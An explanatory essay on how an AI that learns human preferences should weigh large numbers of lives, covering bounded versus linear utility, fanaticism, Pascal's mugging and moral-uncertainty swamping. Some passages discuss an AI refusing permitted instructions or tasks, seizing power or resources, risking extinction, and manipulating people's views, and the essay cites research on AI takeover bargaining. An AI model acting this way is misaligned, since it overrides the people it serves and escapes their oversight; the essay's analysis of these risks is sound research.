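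The advice to avoid ambiguous situations also works better for decisions about creating people than for decisions about rescuing them. An AI can decline to breed willing slaves, but if a disaster already threatens a billion people, it can't avoid the situation and needs some way to weigh small numbers of deaths against large ones.

People may also predict their own preferences badly. Armstrong imagines a rich person who says they would save money if they were poor, but who would in fact spend it. The AI could follow what the person says now, but they might resent that once they were poor. Or it could follow what they would want when poor, but that may depend on how they became poor, which the AI could influence. Armstrong is willing to discard a prediction that rests on a factual mistake, such as assuming that one would still have a personal accountant to ask for advice when poor.

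Someone might likewise insist today on counting every life in a catastrophe, then go numb after the first hundred deaths. Neither reaction contains an obvious factual error. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes people's wrong predictions of their own later preferences as a known problem with short hypotheticals, and as a strong practical reason to study preferences over time. But few people will live through enough catastrophes for such study to help here.

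### People with no view, and people with strong theories

Many people have no opinion about how lives should add up. In *Resolving human values*, Armstrong gives a preference the person hasn't formed an initial weight of zero, then estimates the average weight they would give it in futures where they formed a view without undue influence from the AI. In his example, a person might oppose liposuction if a description of it begins "lazy people can cheat by..." but accept it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by...". The average would depend on how often the learner assumes the person hears each description.

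Averaging can also produce a view the person would never hold. If someone is equally likely to become a committed believer in linear aggregation or to reject it completely, the AI would give it half weight. The person will disagree with the AI either way, and Armstrong notes that the AI might then have a reason to manipulate them into holding the view it had calculated.

Some wishes refer to themselves. "Give less weight to simple principles" is itself a simple principle, and "my wish to help in proportion should count for more than it does" would keep increasing its own weight. The 2019 plan prevents this by ranking wishes so that each can affect only those below it. A more common problem is that many people would reject any utility function an AI presented as their own, simply because they don't like being told what they want. In the 2018 version, Armstrong suggests ignoring the objection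 if the person would object equally to any utility function. That would be a mistake if some of those people had also noticed a real error in how the function valued lives.

Philosophers pose a different difficulty because, as Armstrong describes them, they have especially strong wishes for consistency, simplicity and logic. Suppose a philosopher starts with the same weights as the shopper, 10 and 4, but has a taste for simple principles that quadruples the second. The weights are then 10 and 16, so the second now outweighs the first, even though the philosopher and the shopper feel exactly the same about birds. Some people go further and strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, to a mixture that is 99.99 percent total utilitarianism. Armstrong thinks that giving such wishes more weight makes the result more elegant but increases the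 risk of losing things people value.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is more pessimistic. It argues that people often recommend ways of reasoning about preferences that would be disastrous if an AI adopted them, so each extra level of such reasoning makes the AI less trustworthy. Wei Dai worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would then rely more on their ordinary preferences. For scope insensitivity, that would favour the flat response to numbers, and someone else would have to decide when a person's meta-preferences were too bad to use.

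### Generalising from familiar cases

Armstrong initially thought that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to every possible situation. Wei Dai doubted this because, although he values positive conscious experiences, he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. People try to settle such questions by doing philosophy, and nobody knows how to teach that to a machine. Armstrong answered that the problem belongs to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to, but he agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it. A learner faces this problem before the question of linear aggregation, because it must know which things to count before it can add them up.

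A commenter on *Some Comments* proposed that the AI should list every reasonable way to generalise and ask people about the cases where these differ. This is a sensible way to learn many preferences, but linear and bounded curves that match for ordinary rescues differ only for enormous ones. The AI would therefore ask mostly about the extreme situations where Armstrong's plan gives people's answers the least weight. The reply was that people's answers about such cases tend to be contradictory and poorly thought out.

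Armstrong's later work considers how an AI's goals should change as its understanding of the world changes. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) warns that things could go badly wrong if the AI's understanding improves while its goals keep their original naive definitions.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) offers another proposal. It addresses what it calls the value generalization problem, which is that an AI sees people's attitudes to only a small share of the outcomes they care about. De Font-Reaulx argues that people's values stand in rational relations to each other, so a learner can infer some from others. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because people value their health and a scorpion threatens it.

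In this account, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that it affects.

Here r(o) is the value of *o* for its own sake, and Impact is how much *o* changes the expected value of *x*. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine would lower her chance of flu from 20 to 5 percent, and having flu is worth −100 to her. The vaccine's impact is −5 − (−20) = 15, so she values it at 15 if the injection itself is worth nothing to her. A utility function would record the 15 but not the reason for it. Knowing the reason lets a learner predict that she would value the vaccine at zero if she were already immune.

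If the learner can find out what the person thinks each gift achieves, this could help it separate concern for birds from the satisfaction of giving, which would count towards r(o) for the donation.

But the shape of the curve depends on which outcomes the learner gives the formula, because the formula adds up the effects on those outcomes. If the learner treats each bird's survival as a separate outcome with the same value, it has already made the rescue's value linear in the number of birds, so protecting 200,000 birds for certain is worth a hundred times as much as protecting 2,000. If the outcome the shopper cares about is "birds no longer die in oil ponds", both rescues may be worth the same.

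De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about values that depend on false beliefs, such as when someone wants to smoke because they think smoking is harmless. If a shopper wrongly expects the larger rescue to fail, the AI could correct that belief and ask for a new offer. But a shopper might offer the same amount for small and large rescues without having any false belief about them.

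## Timid and fanatical objectives

A preference learner may weigh the surveys, the moral arguments and people's wishes about their own preferences, and still not know whether the value of saving lives has an upper bound. This hardly matters at everyday stakes, where a bounded value function can be almost linear, but it matters a great deal at extreme stakes, where either answer leads an AI to choices that few people would accept.

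### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and their probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
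|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Refusing any single trade seems too cautious, since it means giving up a life ten times as long to avoid a tiny extra risk. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

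Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- A timid theory sometimes refuses any gain, however large, to avoid a slight drop in probability. It does so however strictly one defines "slight".
- A fanatical theory (they call it reckless) will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. For every sure good and every probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is better.
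- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

To see why, suppose a theory isn't timid. Then there is some drop in probability, say 0.1 percent, that a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for. Given any sure good, a bigger prize at 99.9 percent is better, a still bigger one at 99.8 percent is better again, and after enough steps the probability is as small as one likes. If the theory is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure good, so the theory is fanatical.

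The only other option is to give up transitivity. An AI that did this could accept every trade, pay to get its first ticket back, and then start again.

An AI that maximizes expected value has a fanatical objective if value has no ceiling and a timid one if it does. Without a ceiling, for any sure good there is some prize worth more than a trillion times as much, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of that prize is better. With a ceiling, some sure good is worth more than 99.9 percent of the ceiling, so it is better than a 99.9 percent chance of anything else, however valuable.

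Concave utility therefore prevents fanaticism only if it is also bounded. The table shows how many lives a one-in-a-trillion gamble would have to save if it succeeded for an AI to prefer it to saving 1,000 people for certain.

| Utility function | Lives the long shot must offer |
|---|---|
| Linear, n | more than 10^15 |
| Square root, √n | more than 10^27 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + n) | a number with about three trillion digits |
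| Bounded, n/(n + 1,000) | no number is enough |

An AI that valued years of life by the same logarithm would accept about 1,000 of the devil's trades and then stop, because multiplying the years by ten adds too little to a logarithm that is already large. If the devil squared the number of years each time instead, the AI would keep trading.

### An AI with a ceiling

Suppose an AI has learned the bounded utility function

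u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/1,000,000),

where n is the number of lives saved. In the earlier choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000, this AI takes the gamble, just as a linear one would.

Now suppose the AI can save 10 million people for certain, which scores 0.99995. A 99.99 percent chance of saving more people scores at most 0.9999, however many they are. The AI therefore refuses a 99.99 percent chance of saving a billion people and lets 990 million of them die to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of saving nobody.

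Perhaps 10 million lives are so important that even a slight risk to them should count heavily. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which even the safer option will probably save nobody. A raffle has a 10 percent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change the machine so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. Each version seems clearly better than the one before, but after 1,000 changes the machine saves either a vast number of people or nobody.

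The AI above accepts the first five changes and refuses the sixth. The sixth would give a 9.9 percent chance of saving a billion people instead of 100 million, but also a 0.1 percent chance of saving 994 people instead of 995. So the AI is timid even when it isn't protecting something precious that it is sure to get.

Bounded objectives have worse implications for harms than for benefits. Suppose an AI scores *d* deaths as −(1 − exp(−d/1,000,000)), so that each further death lowers the score by less than the one before. It would rather take a 99.99 percent chance of a billion deaths, with a 0.01 percent chance of none, than accept 10 million deaths for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit on value even less plausible than an upper limit, because further years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

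### When distant events change the choice

A ceiling can also make an AI's choices depend on things it can't affect. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, describes a rescue whose value changes because someone in a distant galaxy has decided to attempt one too.

Suppose an AI with the bounded function above chooses between a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 10 million people and a 50 percent chance of saving a billion. In the second column, 10 million people in another galaxy will also survive in exactly the cases where the larger rescue would work. This could happen without contact between the galaxies if both outcomes depended on the same unknown fact of physics.

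| Option | Utility gained, no distant rescue | Utility gained, with distant rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 50% chance of saving a billion | 0.5 | 0.00002 |

With the distant rescue, the AI picks the 1 in 10,000 chance. Whenever the larger rescue would succeed, the distant survivors have already brought the AI's utility close to its ceiling, so the extra billion people add almost nothing to it.

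As the earlier example with 8 billion extra people showed, an exponential curve avoids the simplest version of this problem, in which the same number of distant people survive whatever happens. Many other bounded curves, such as n/(n + 1,000), don't avoid even that version. An AI could apply the curve only to local lives, but then two AIs in different places would value the same rescue differently.

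A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out strange long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia with a well-documented history of happy lives and a remote possibility that earlier generations faked the records. If the records are true, value is already near its ceiling, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An AI with bounded utility might therefore give up that benefit for an action that would help only a few people, and only if the records were fake.

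### Where to put the ceiling

Raising the ceiling makes timidity rarer but makes the AI more likely to gamble on long shots. In the same exponential curve, let *s* be the number we divide n by, which was 1,000,000 above.

| Value of s | Sure rescue above which the AI refuses a 99.99% chance of any larger one | Most that a one-in-a-trillion chance can ever be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.2 million lives | a millionth of a life |
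| 10 billion | 92 billion lives | a hundredth of a life |
| 10^20 | 9.2 × 10^20 lives | 100 million lives |

The middle row works well for rescuing people who are alive today. There are too few of them to bring the AI near its ceiling, and it won't abandon them for a one-in-a-trillion promise. But if the AI is planning for the distant future, it would choose 100 billion future lives for certain over a 99.99 percent chance of 10^52. The 10 billion figure came from the size of today's population, not from evidence about what anyone values.

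A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, made a similar objection. A ceiling at a practical figure looks like scope insensitivity, while an AI with an astronomically high ceiling behaves in practice like one with no ceiling. The author replied that their own ceiling was very high, above their hopes for a good future with superhuman AI, but not wildly above them. They had imagined better and better utopias and noticed that the improvements seemed to shrink. This is some evidence for such a ceiling, but a person who can't properly imagine large numbers would notice the same thing.

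The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that people who believe in a ceiling on value do so because of common-sense intuition, and that such a ceiling would probably be very low on a cosmic scale. He guesses that a future confined to our solar system, but ideal by common-sense standards, would already be more than halfway to the ceiling. An AI with this ceiling wouldn't trade a guarantee of that future for a 50% chance of one spread over billions of galaxies.

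A learner might do even worse if it inferred its ceiling directly from behaviour. People offer about the same amount to save very different numbers of birds, which could suggest a ceiling at a few thousand animals. Their refusals of small bets can imply an absurdly low ceiling, as Rabin's theorem shows for money.

### A bet that doubles everything

An AI whose utility is linear in value, with no ceiling, would accept a bet that doubles everything of value with probability 51 percent and otherwise destroys it all, because the bet multiplies expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. If it won and were offered the same bet again, it would accept again, with twice as much at stake.

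| Rounds | Expected value, compared with the start | Chance that anything survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 35 | 2.00 | about 1 in 17 billion |
| 100 | 7.24 | about 1 in 10^29 |

After ten rounds, expected value is up 22 percent, but this average comes from a 0.12 percent chance of having 1,024 times as much and a 99.88 percent chance of having nothing. The AI would never want to stop, so if the offers continue it will almost certainly destroy everything.

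An AI with square-root utility refuses this bet because a win multiplies its utility by only 1.41. But it accepts if a win quadruples everything, since that doubles its utility, and its chance of survival then falls just as fast.

The AI with the ceiling eventually stops betting, but a ceiling in the millions doesn't make it careful with thousands of lives. With u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/1,000,000), it accepts the original bet whenever fewer than about 40,000 lives are at stake. Starting with 1,000 lives, it would stop only after winning six rounds in a row, so it would have a 98 percent chance of losing everyone.

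### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* discusses a finite version, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger says we live in a simulation and threatens to step outside it and create a vast number of suffering people unless you pay $5.

Suppose an AI thinks there is one chance in 10^20 that the stranger is telling the truth, and the stranger mentions 10^30 victims. The expected number of victims is 10^10, more than the number of people alive. An AI that adds up suffering linearly will pay the $5, and would pay much more. If the AI hesitates, the stranger can mention a bigger number.

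One defence is to refuse all threats, because agents that never give in receive fewer of them. According to the essay, this is true but doesn't help against someone who wants to carry out the threat anyway. The mugger could also replace the threat with a promise to create 10^30 happy people.

Another defence is that the AI should give less credence to larger claims. One reader of the essay described an agent that values each planet equally and thinks the universe contains exactly *n* planets with probability 1/2^n. Its utility has no ceiling, but the expected number of planets is only two, and a promise of many planets is too unlikely to matter. Another reader objected that this requires a very strange starting belief that penalises large numbers. The objection is clearly right in this example, since the agent would begin by giving 100 planets less than one chance in 10^30, and astronomers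 have already found thousands. Starting beliefs that penalise large numbers less would also work, but only if probability falls faster than the numbers grow, and ordinary evidence doesn't guarantee that.

Infinite goods make the problem worse. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatical agent must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain, because it already prefers the same chance of some enormous finite good, and an infinite one would be better still. If such an AI came across a far-fetched physical theory that allowed infinitely many happy lives, it would give up every finite good for a chance to test the theory.

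### Gambles better than all their outcomes

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 …), so the expected prize is infinite. An agent that values every dollar equally should pay any finite price to play. But the prize is always finite, so the agent values the gamble more than any prize it could win.

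In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) show how this can cost such an agent money. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers her $100 and a ticket to a separate St Petersburg gamble in exchange for hers. Lin pays $50 for a ride to make the swap. On arrival she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so that ticket is now worth $16. She still values her own unplayed ticket above any finite sum, so she keeps it and has wasted $50. Any other result would have changed her mind too, and she could have worked this out before leaving home.

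Beckstead and Thomas prove that the underlying problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. By the definition of fanaticism, there is a prize so large that a ½ chance of it beats some sure good, then another so large that a ¼ chance of it beats the first prize for certain, and so on. A single gamble that offers all these prizes at these probabilities is better than every one of its own outcomes. A fanatical theory must therefore reject one of two principles that seem obvious:

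- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B.
- If A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, then A is at least as good as B.

The timid theories they examine can keep both, which is probably the best argument for a ceiling.

The philosopher Vann McGee makes a related argument, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines. An agent with unbounded utility will accept an infinite series of bets, each favourable on its own, that together guarantee a loss. Here is a simple version with coin tosses and units of utility:

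| Bet | Lose this if the first heads is on toss | Win this if the first heads is on toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (lose 1) | 2 (win 3) |
| 2 | 2 (lose 4) | 3 (win 9) |
| 3 | 3 (lose 10) | 4 (win 21) |
| 4 | 4 (lose 22) | 5 (win 45) |

In every bet, the win is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large, so the agent accepts. But after taking all the bets, the agent ends up one unit down whichever toss gives the first heads. If it comes on toss 3, for example, the agent wins 9 from the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes have to keep growing, which is impossible if utility has an upper limit.

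McGee admits that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but thinks it would be surprising if rational behaviour depended on facing only finitely many choices. A reader of the essay compared the argument to adding −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 …, which gives different answers depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians conclude from this only that some series have no sum, not that there must be a largest number.

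The reader makes a good point, but an AI with no ceiling can get into trouble even if the bets stop. If it accepts the first 20, it has about one chance in two million of winning three million units, and it loses one unit with a probability of more than 99.9999 percent. It gains half a unit on average.

### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

Timidity also has strange consequences, so some philosophers think fanaticism may be correct. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines two reasons for thinking so.

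The first is the case of the distant galaxy. It relies on the principle that if something far away is the same whichever option one picks, it can't affect which option is better. Russell shows that this principle can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and toss one extra coin:

| Extra coin | Lives from lottery X | Lives from lottery Y | Total |
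|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | twice W, minus 1 | twice W |
| Tails | twice W, minus 1 | 1 | twice W |

X has a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7 and so on. X always creates one life fewer than W does at the same probability, so X is worse than W, and so is Y. By the principle, X here and Y in a distant galaxy should be worse than W in both places, but the two options create the same total number of lives whatever happens.

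The contradiction disappears if the principle covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and this weaker principle still supports fanaticism. But Russell sees no obvious reason why distant events should be irrelevant to finite gambles but relevant to infinite ones.

The second argument comes from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism must choose between a safe option and a risky one, and is unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that in some cases the risky option is better because of this uncertainty, although it would not be better given any particular answer. This person knows that years of archaeology would change their mind whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks it is more absurd to ignore that future judgement than to accept fanaticism.

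But Lin's trip across town has the same flaw. Russell proves that fanatical agents must also sometimes prefer an option even though they know they would no longer prefer it after learning more, whatever they learned. So the principle behind Wilkinson's argument also counts against fanaticism. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

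### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An AI could instead keep linear utility and ignore any outcome less likely than some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. It would then refuse Pascal's mugger without valuing the billionth life less than the first. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each less likely than the threshold, and an AI that listed them separately would ignore them all. The rule also fails if an AI applies it to each choice in turn. In the doubling bet, every round has a 51 percent chance of success, so the threshold would never stop the AI from betting again. If the AI evaluated whole plans instead, it would stop after 17 rounds, with about one chance in 94,000 that anything survives. If 10 million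 copies of an AI each ignored a separate one-in-10-million risk of disaster, one disaster would happen on average.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of a gamble except to break ties. This deals with the problem of how finely to divide outcomes, but the probability threshold creates extreme timidity. If the probability of saving 10^80 lives were just below the threshold, that chance would be no better than a chance of saving one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differed by only a trillionth of a percent.

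### Decision theory as a tool that breaks

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests another response: stop applying formal theories to such cases. Physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and people made reasonable decisions long before anyone wrote down a decision theory. On this view, the theory stops being useful when probabilities are small enough and values large enough, and nobody should expect a precise boundary.

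The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that dropping the formulas doesn't avoid the trilemma, because anyone with a settled disposition to respond to each of the devil's offers will be timid, fanatical or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance, because anyone who met the devil would have to rethink so much about the world that they can't know now what the best response would be.

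That reply works better for a person than for an AI. An AI will respond to every offer in some way, even if it stops and asks someone. If its designers refuse to choose a policy for extreme cases, its training will determine one that nobody has examined. Still, Schwitzgebel gives a good reason not to let an AI apply one formula to everything from everyday rescues to choices involving 10^52 lives.

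### Appetite for resources and risk

If an AI counts future lives linearly, almost any chance of controlling the future outweighs the present. A one-in-a-million chance of filling the universe with 10^52 happy lives is worth 10^46 lives on average, so such an AI would risk everyone alive today for it. It would also seek as many resources as possible, since it could always use more to create or save lives.

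Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, show how much a ceiling could matter when an AI's goals have turned out wrong. If the AI values resources linearly and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to value their own wealth, *w* dollars, at 1 − exp(−0.01w). If such an AI thought humans were 51 percent likely to pay what they promised, about $394 would be enough. If it instead valued dollars the way the AI with the ceiling on lives values lives, at 1 − exp(−w/1,000,000), it would need about $3.94 million.

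Timidity that would be disastrous in a rescue service could be useful in an AI's attitude to its own money. Thornley and MacAskill warn against giving an AI the same curve for human welfare if promoting welfare is its only goal. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do enormous good because of a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

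The exponential curve makes this possible because it has an upper limit but no lower limit. An AI with this curve is timid about good outcomes and fanatical about bad ones. For example, if n = −30,000,000 stands for a future as bad as 30 million lives are good, its utility is about −10 trillion, so a one-in-a-trillion risk of that future would outweigh any possible gain.

A timid AI may also want a lot of resources, but to make its success more certain. Once it is 99.99 percent sure of saving 10 million people, saving additional people adds almost nothing, while extra guards and backup systems could still raise the probability. Thornley and MacAskill consider a similar worry, that a cautious AI might seize power to prevent catastrophes. They argue that it would usually prefer to cooperate, as long as it thought it was more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in a takeover, and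 could use the money to make any catastrophe less severe.

They also think that reasoning wouldn't lead an AI to abandon an exponential curve. Such a curve satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so the usual tricks for exploiting inconsistent agents wouldn't work on the AI. If an AI had mistakenly learned this curve from people's flat offers, checking its preferences for consistency wouldn't reveal the error.

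### How language models handle such gambles

Language models have begun to show both tendencies. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. Most gave low, finite answers, much as people do, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

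This caution mostly disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21. At least 25 of the 28 models then bid exactly that. Limiting the game can't improve it, so a model that bids $10 for the full version and $21 for the shorter one is inconsistent. The low bids in the original game are therefore poor evidence of a ceiling, and may have come from familiarity with a famous puzzle or from the difficulty of calculating with infinity. In another version, Huang and colleagues told the models that they had $100 or $10,000 to spend, and classified 13 of the 28 as bidding like expected-value maximisers, close to everything they had.

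Newer models generally seem to be moving towards maximizing expected value. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at only 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly risk-neutral. Many leading models' choices also depended surprisingly little on whether the prize was money or something else. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to take part. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models may be heading towards two extremes, inflexible risk neutrality and excessive refusal. They tested only even odds, so their results don't show what these models would do with a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

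Training can make models more cautious at enormous stakes, but not yet reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make cautious choices at low stakes, then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. With the best methods, it chose the safe option about 70 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training. An AI that takes the fanatical gamble the other 30 percent of the time is still unsafe, especially if it gets many chances.

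Caution can also spread to things it wasn't meant for. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to follow a written description of an agent that is cautious about its own resources. The models that learned this best also became more cautious, to a lesser degree, about gambles with lives and with a user's money. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, became so cautious that it turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. A developer who wants an AI to be timid about its own money therefore has to check that it hasn't become timid about saving people.

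## Acting while unsure which curve is right

A preference learner that is unsure whether value has a ceiling could give each possibility a probability and average the two. When the numbers are large enough, an AI acting on this average will accept almost exactly the same gambles as it would under linear aggregation, even if it is nearly certain that linear aggregation is wrong.

### Why averaging is not a compromise

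Suppose an AI considers two hypotheses about what people value. Under the capped hypothesis, the first million lives saved are worth 1 each, and further lives add nothing. Under the linear hypothesis, every life saved is worth 1. The AI is 99 percent confident in the capped hypothesis, and it weights the value under each hypothesis by its confidence in that hypothesis.

| Lives saved | Capped value × 99% | Linear value × 1% |
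|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| 1 million | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| 99 million | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| 10 billion | 990,000 | 100 million |

The averaged curve becomes a hundred times less steep after a million lives, but it never levels off.

Now suppose the AI can either save a million people for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving 10 billion. Under the capped hypothesis, the certain rescue is worth 1,000,000 and the gamble only 10,000, so the AI is 99 percent confident that the gamble is a hundred times worse. But the gamble's average score is 1,009,900, against 1,000,000 for the certain rescue, so the AI takes it and will probably save nobody. Lowering the AI's confidence in linear value to one in a billion doesn't solve the problem, because it would still gamble if the 1 percent chance were of saving about 10^17 people.

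Philosophers call this swamping. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that swamping happens because averaging takes the stakes into account, which is also what makes averaging attractive. People wear seatbelts although they will probably not crash, and an AI that ignored unlikely hypotheses altogether would lack this kind of prudence.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version for someone who is unsure which theory of value is true. It applies equally to an AI that is unsure what people value. They make three assumptions:

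- Each theory ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function.
- The agent also ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
- If A is at least as good as B according to every theory the agent gives any credence, the agent likes A at least as much as B. If A is also strictly better according to one of them, the agent prefers A.

Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions,

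u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. If every theory agrees that saving more lives is better, and one of the functions has no ceiling, the sum has no ceiling either, and the agent is fanatical. The weights don't have to match the agent's credences, so choosing them more cleverly doesn't help. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could treat this as an objection to using expected utility for uncertainty about values.

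In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) reach a parallel result about creating people. They consider someone who is unsure whether to judge a world by its total well-being, its average or something else, and who maximises expected moral value. In several kinds of choice involving large enough populations, this person sides with the total view or a close relative of it, however little they believe it. One such choice is whether to improve life for people today if doing so raises the risk of human extinction. Greaves and Ord's rough calculations suggest that real future populations may be large enough for this result to hold. They have some sympathy with readers who take it as a reason to reject maximising expected moral value.

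### Rescaling the hypotheses

The calculation above assumed that one life is worth the same under both hypotheses. The hypotheses don't require this, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks the options.

Greaves and Ord use two small populations to show how much the relative scale of moral views matters. One has 4 people with an average well-being of 50, and the other has 16 people with an average of 25. Someone who gives the average and total views 50 percent credence each, and uses these figures without rescaling them, favours the larger population by 87.5 points. Multiplying the average view's figures by a million reverses this preference, although the average view still ranks every population as before.

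A learner could equally assume that the hypotheses agree on the value of saving 10 billion people, rather than on the value of saving one. Each life below the cap would then count 10,000 times as much under the capped hypothesis as under the linear one. With the same 99 percent confidence in the cap, the linear part would overtake the capped part at 990 billion lives instead of 99 million.

Some philosophers have looked for a less arbitrary scale that gives each theory an equal say. Ted Lockhart proposed scaling each theory from its best outcome to its worst, much as Armstrong favours for one person's preferences. This replaces one kind of swamping with another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object with the case of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 1 percent credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99 percent in a bounded form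 of utilitarianism, whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible choices, one lie counts as much as all that agony, and Sophie shouldn't lie even if her credence in the absolute rule is only 0.000001 percent.

A linear utility function has no best outcome, so it can't be rescaled this way unless someone limits the possible outcomes. If those outcomes include a future with 10^52 lives, the linear hypothesis has practically no influence on any decision about rescuing people alive today.

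The AI could avoid this by rescaling separately for each choice, but then an option it would never take can change its decision. Suppose it has 60 percent credence in linear value and 40 percent in capped value. Offered only the certain rescue and the long shot, it takes the long shot. Now suppose it also has a button, which it would never press, that would kill 10 billion people. Under the capped hypothesis, this outcome is worth minus a million. Including the button stretches the linear scale so far that the other two options look almost equal on it. The certain rescue now scores 0.99 and the long shot 0.80, so the AI chooses the certain rescue.

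MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. To do this, the AI divides each hypothesis's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose it gives equal weight to four possible results: saving nobody, a thousand people, a million or 10 billion. The standard deviation is about 500,000 under the capped hypothesis and 4.3 billion under the linear one. After rescaling, a life below the cap counts about 8,700 times as much under the capped hypothesis as under the linear one. With 99 percent credence in the cap, the linear hypothesis contributes more to the combined value only above around 860 billion lives.

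The method requires someone to choose those weights on possible results. It can handle many unbounded theories, but only if the weights are suitable. If the AI gives half the weight to saving two people, a quarter to saving four, an eighth to saving eight and so on, the variance under the linear hypothesis is infinite, so the AI can't use it to rescale that hypothesis. Even when the method works, it produces a sum with fixed positive weights, so Beckstead and Thomas's proof still applies, and the rescaling only changes the point at which the linear part dominates.

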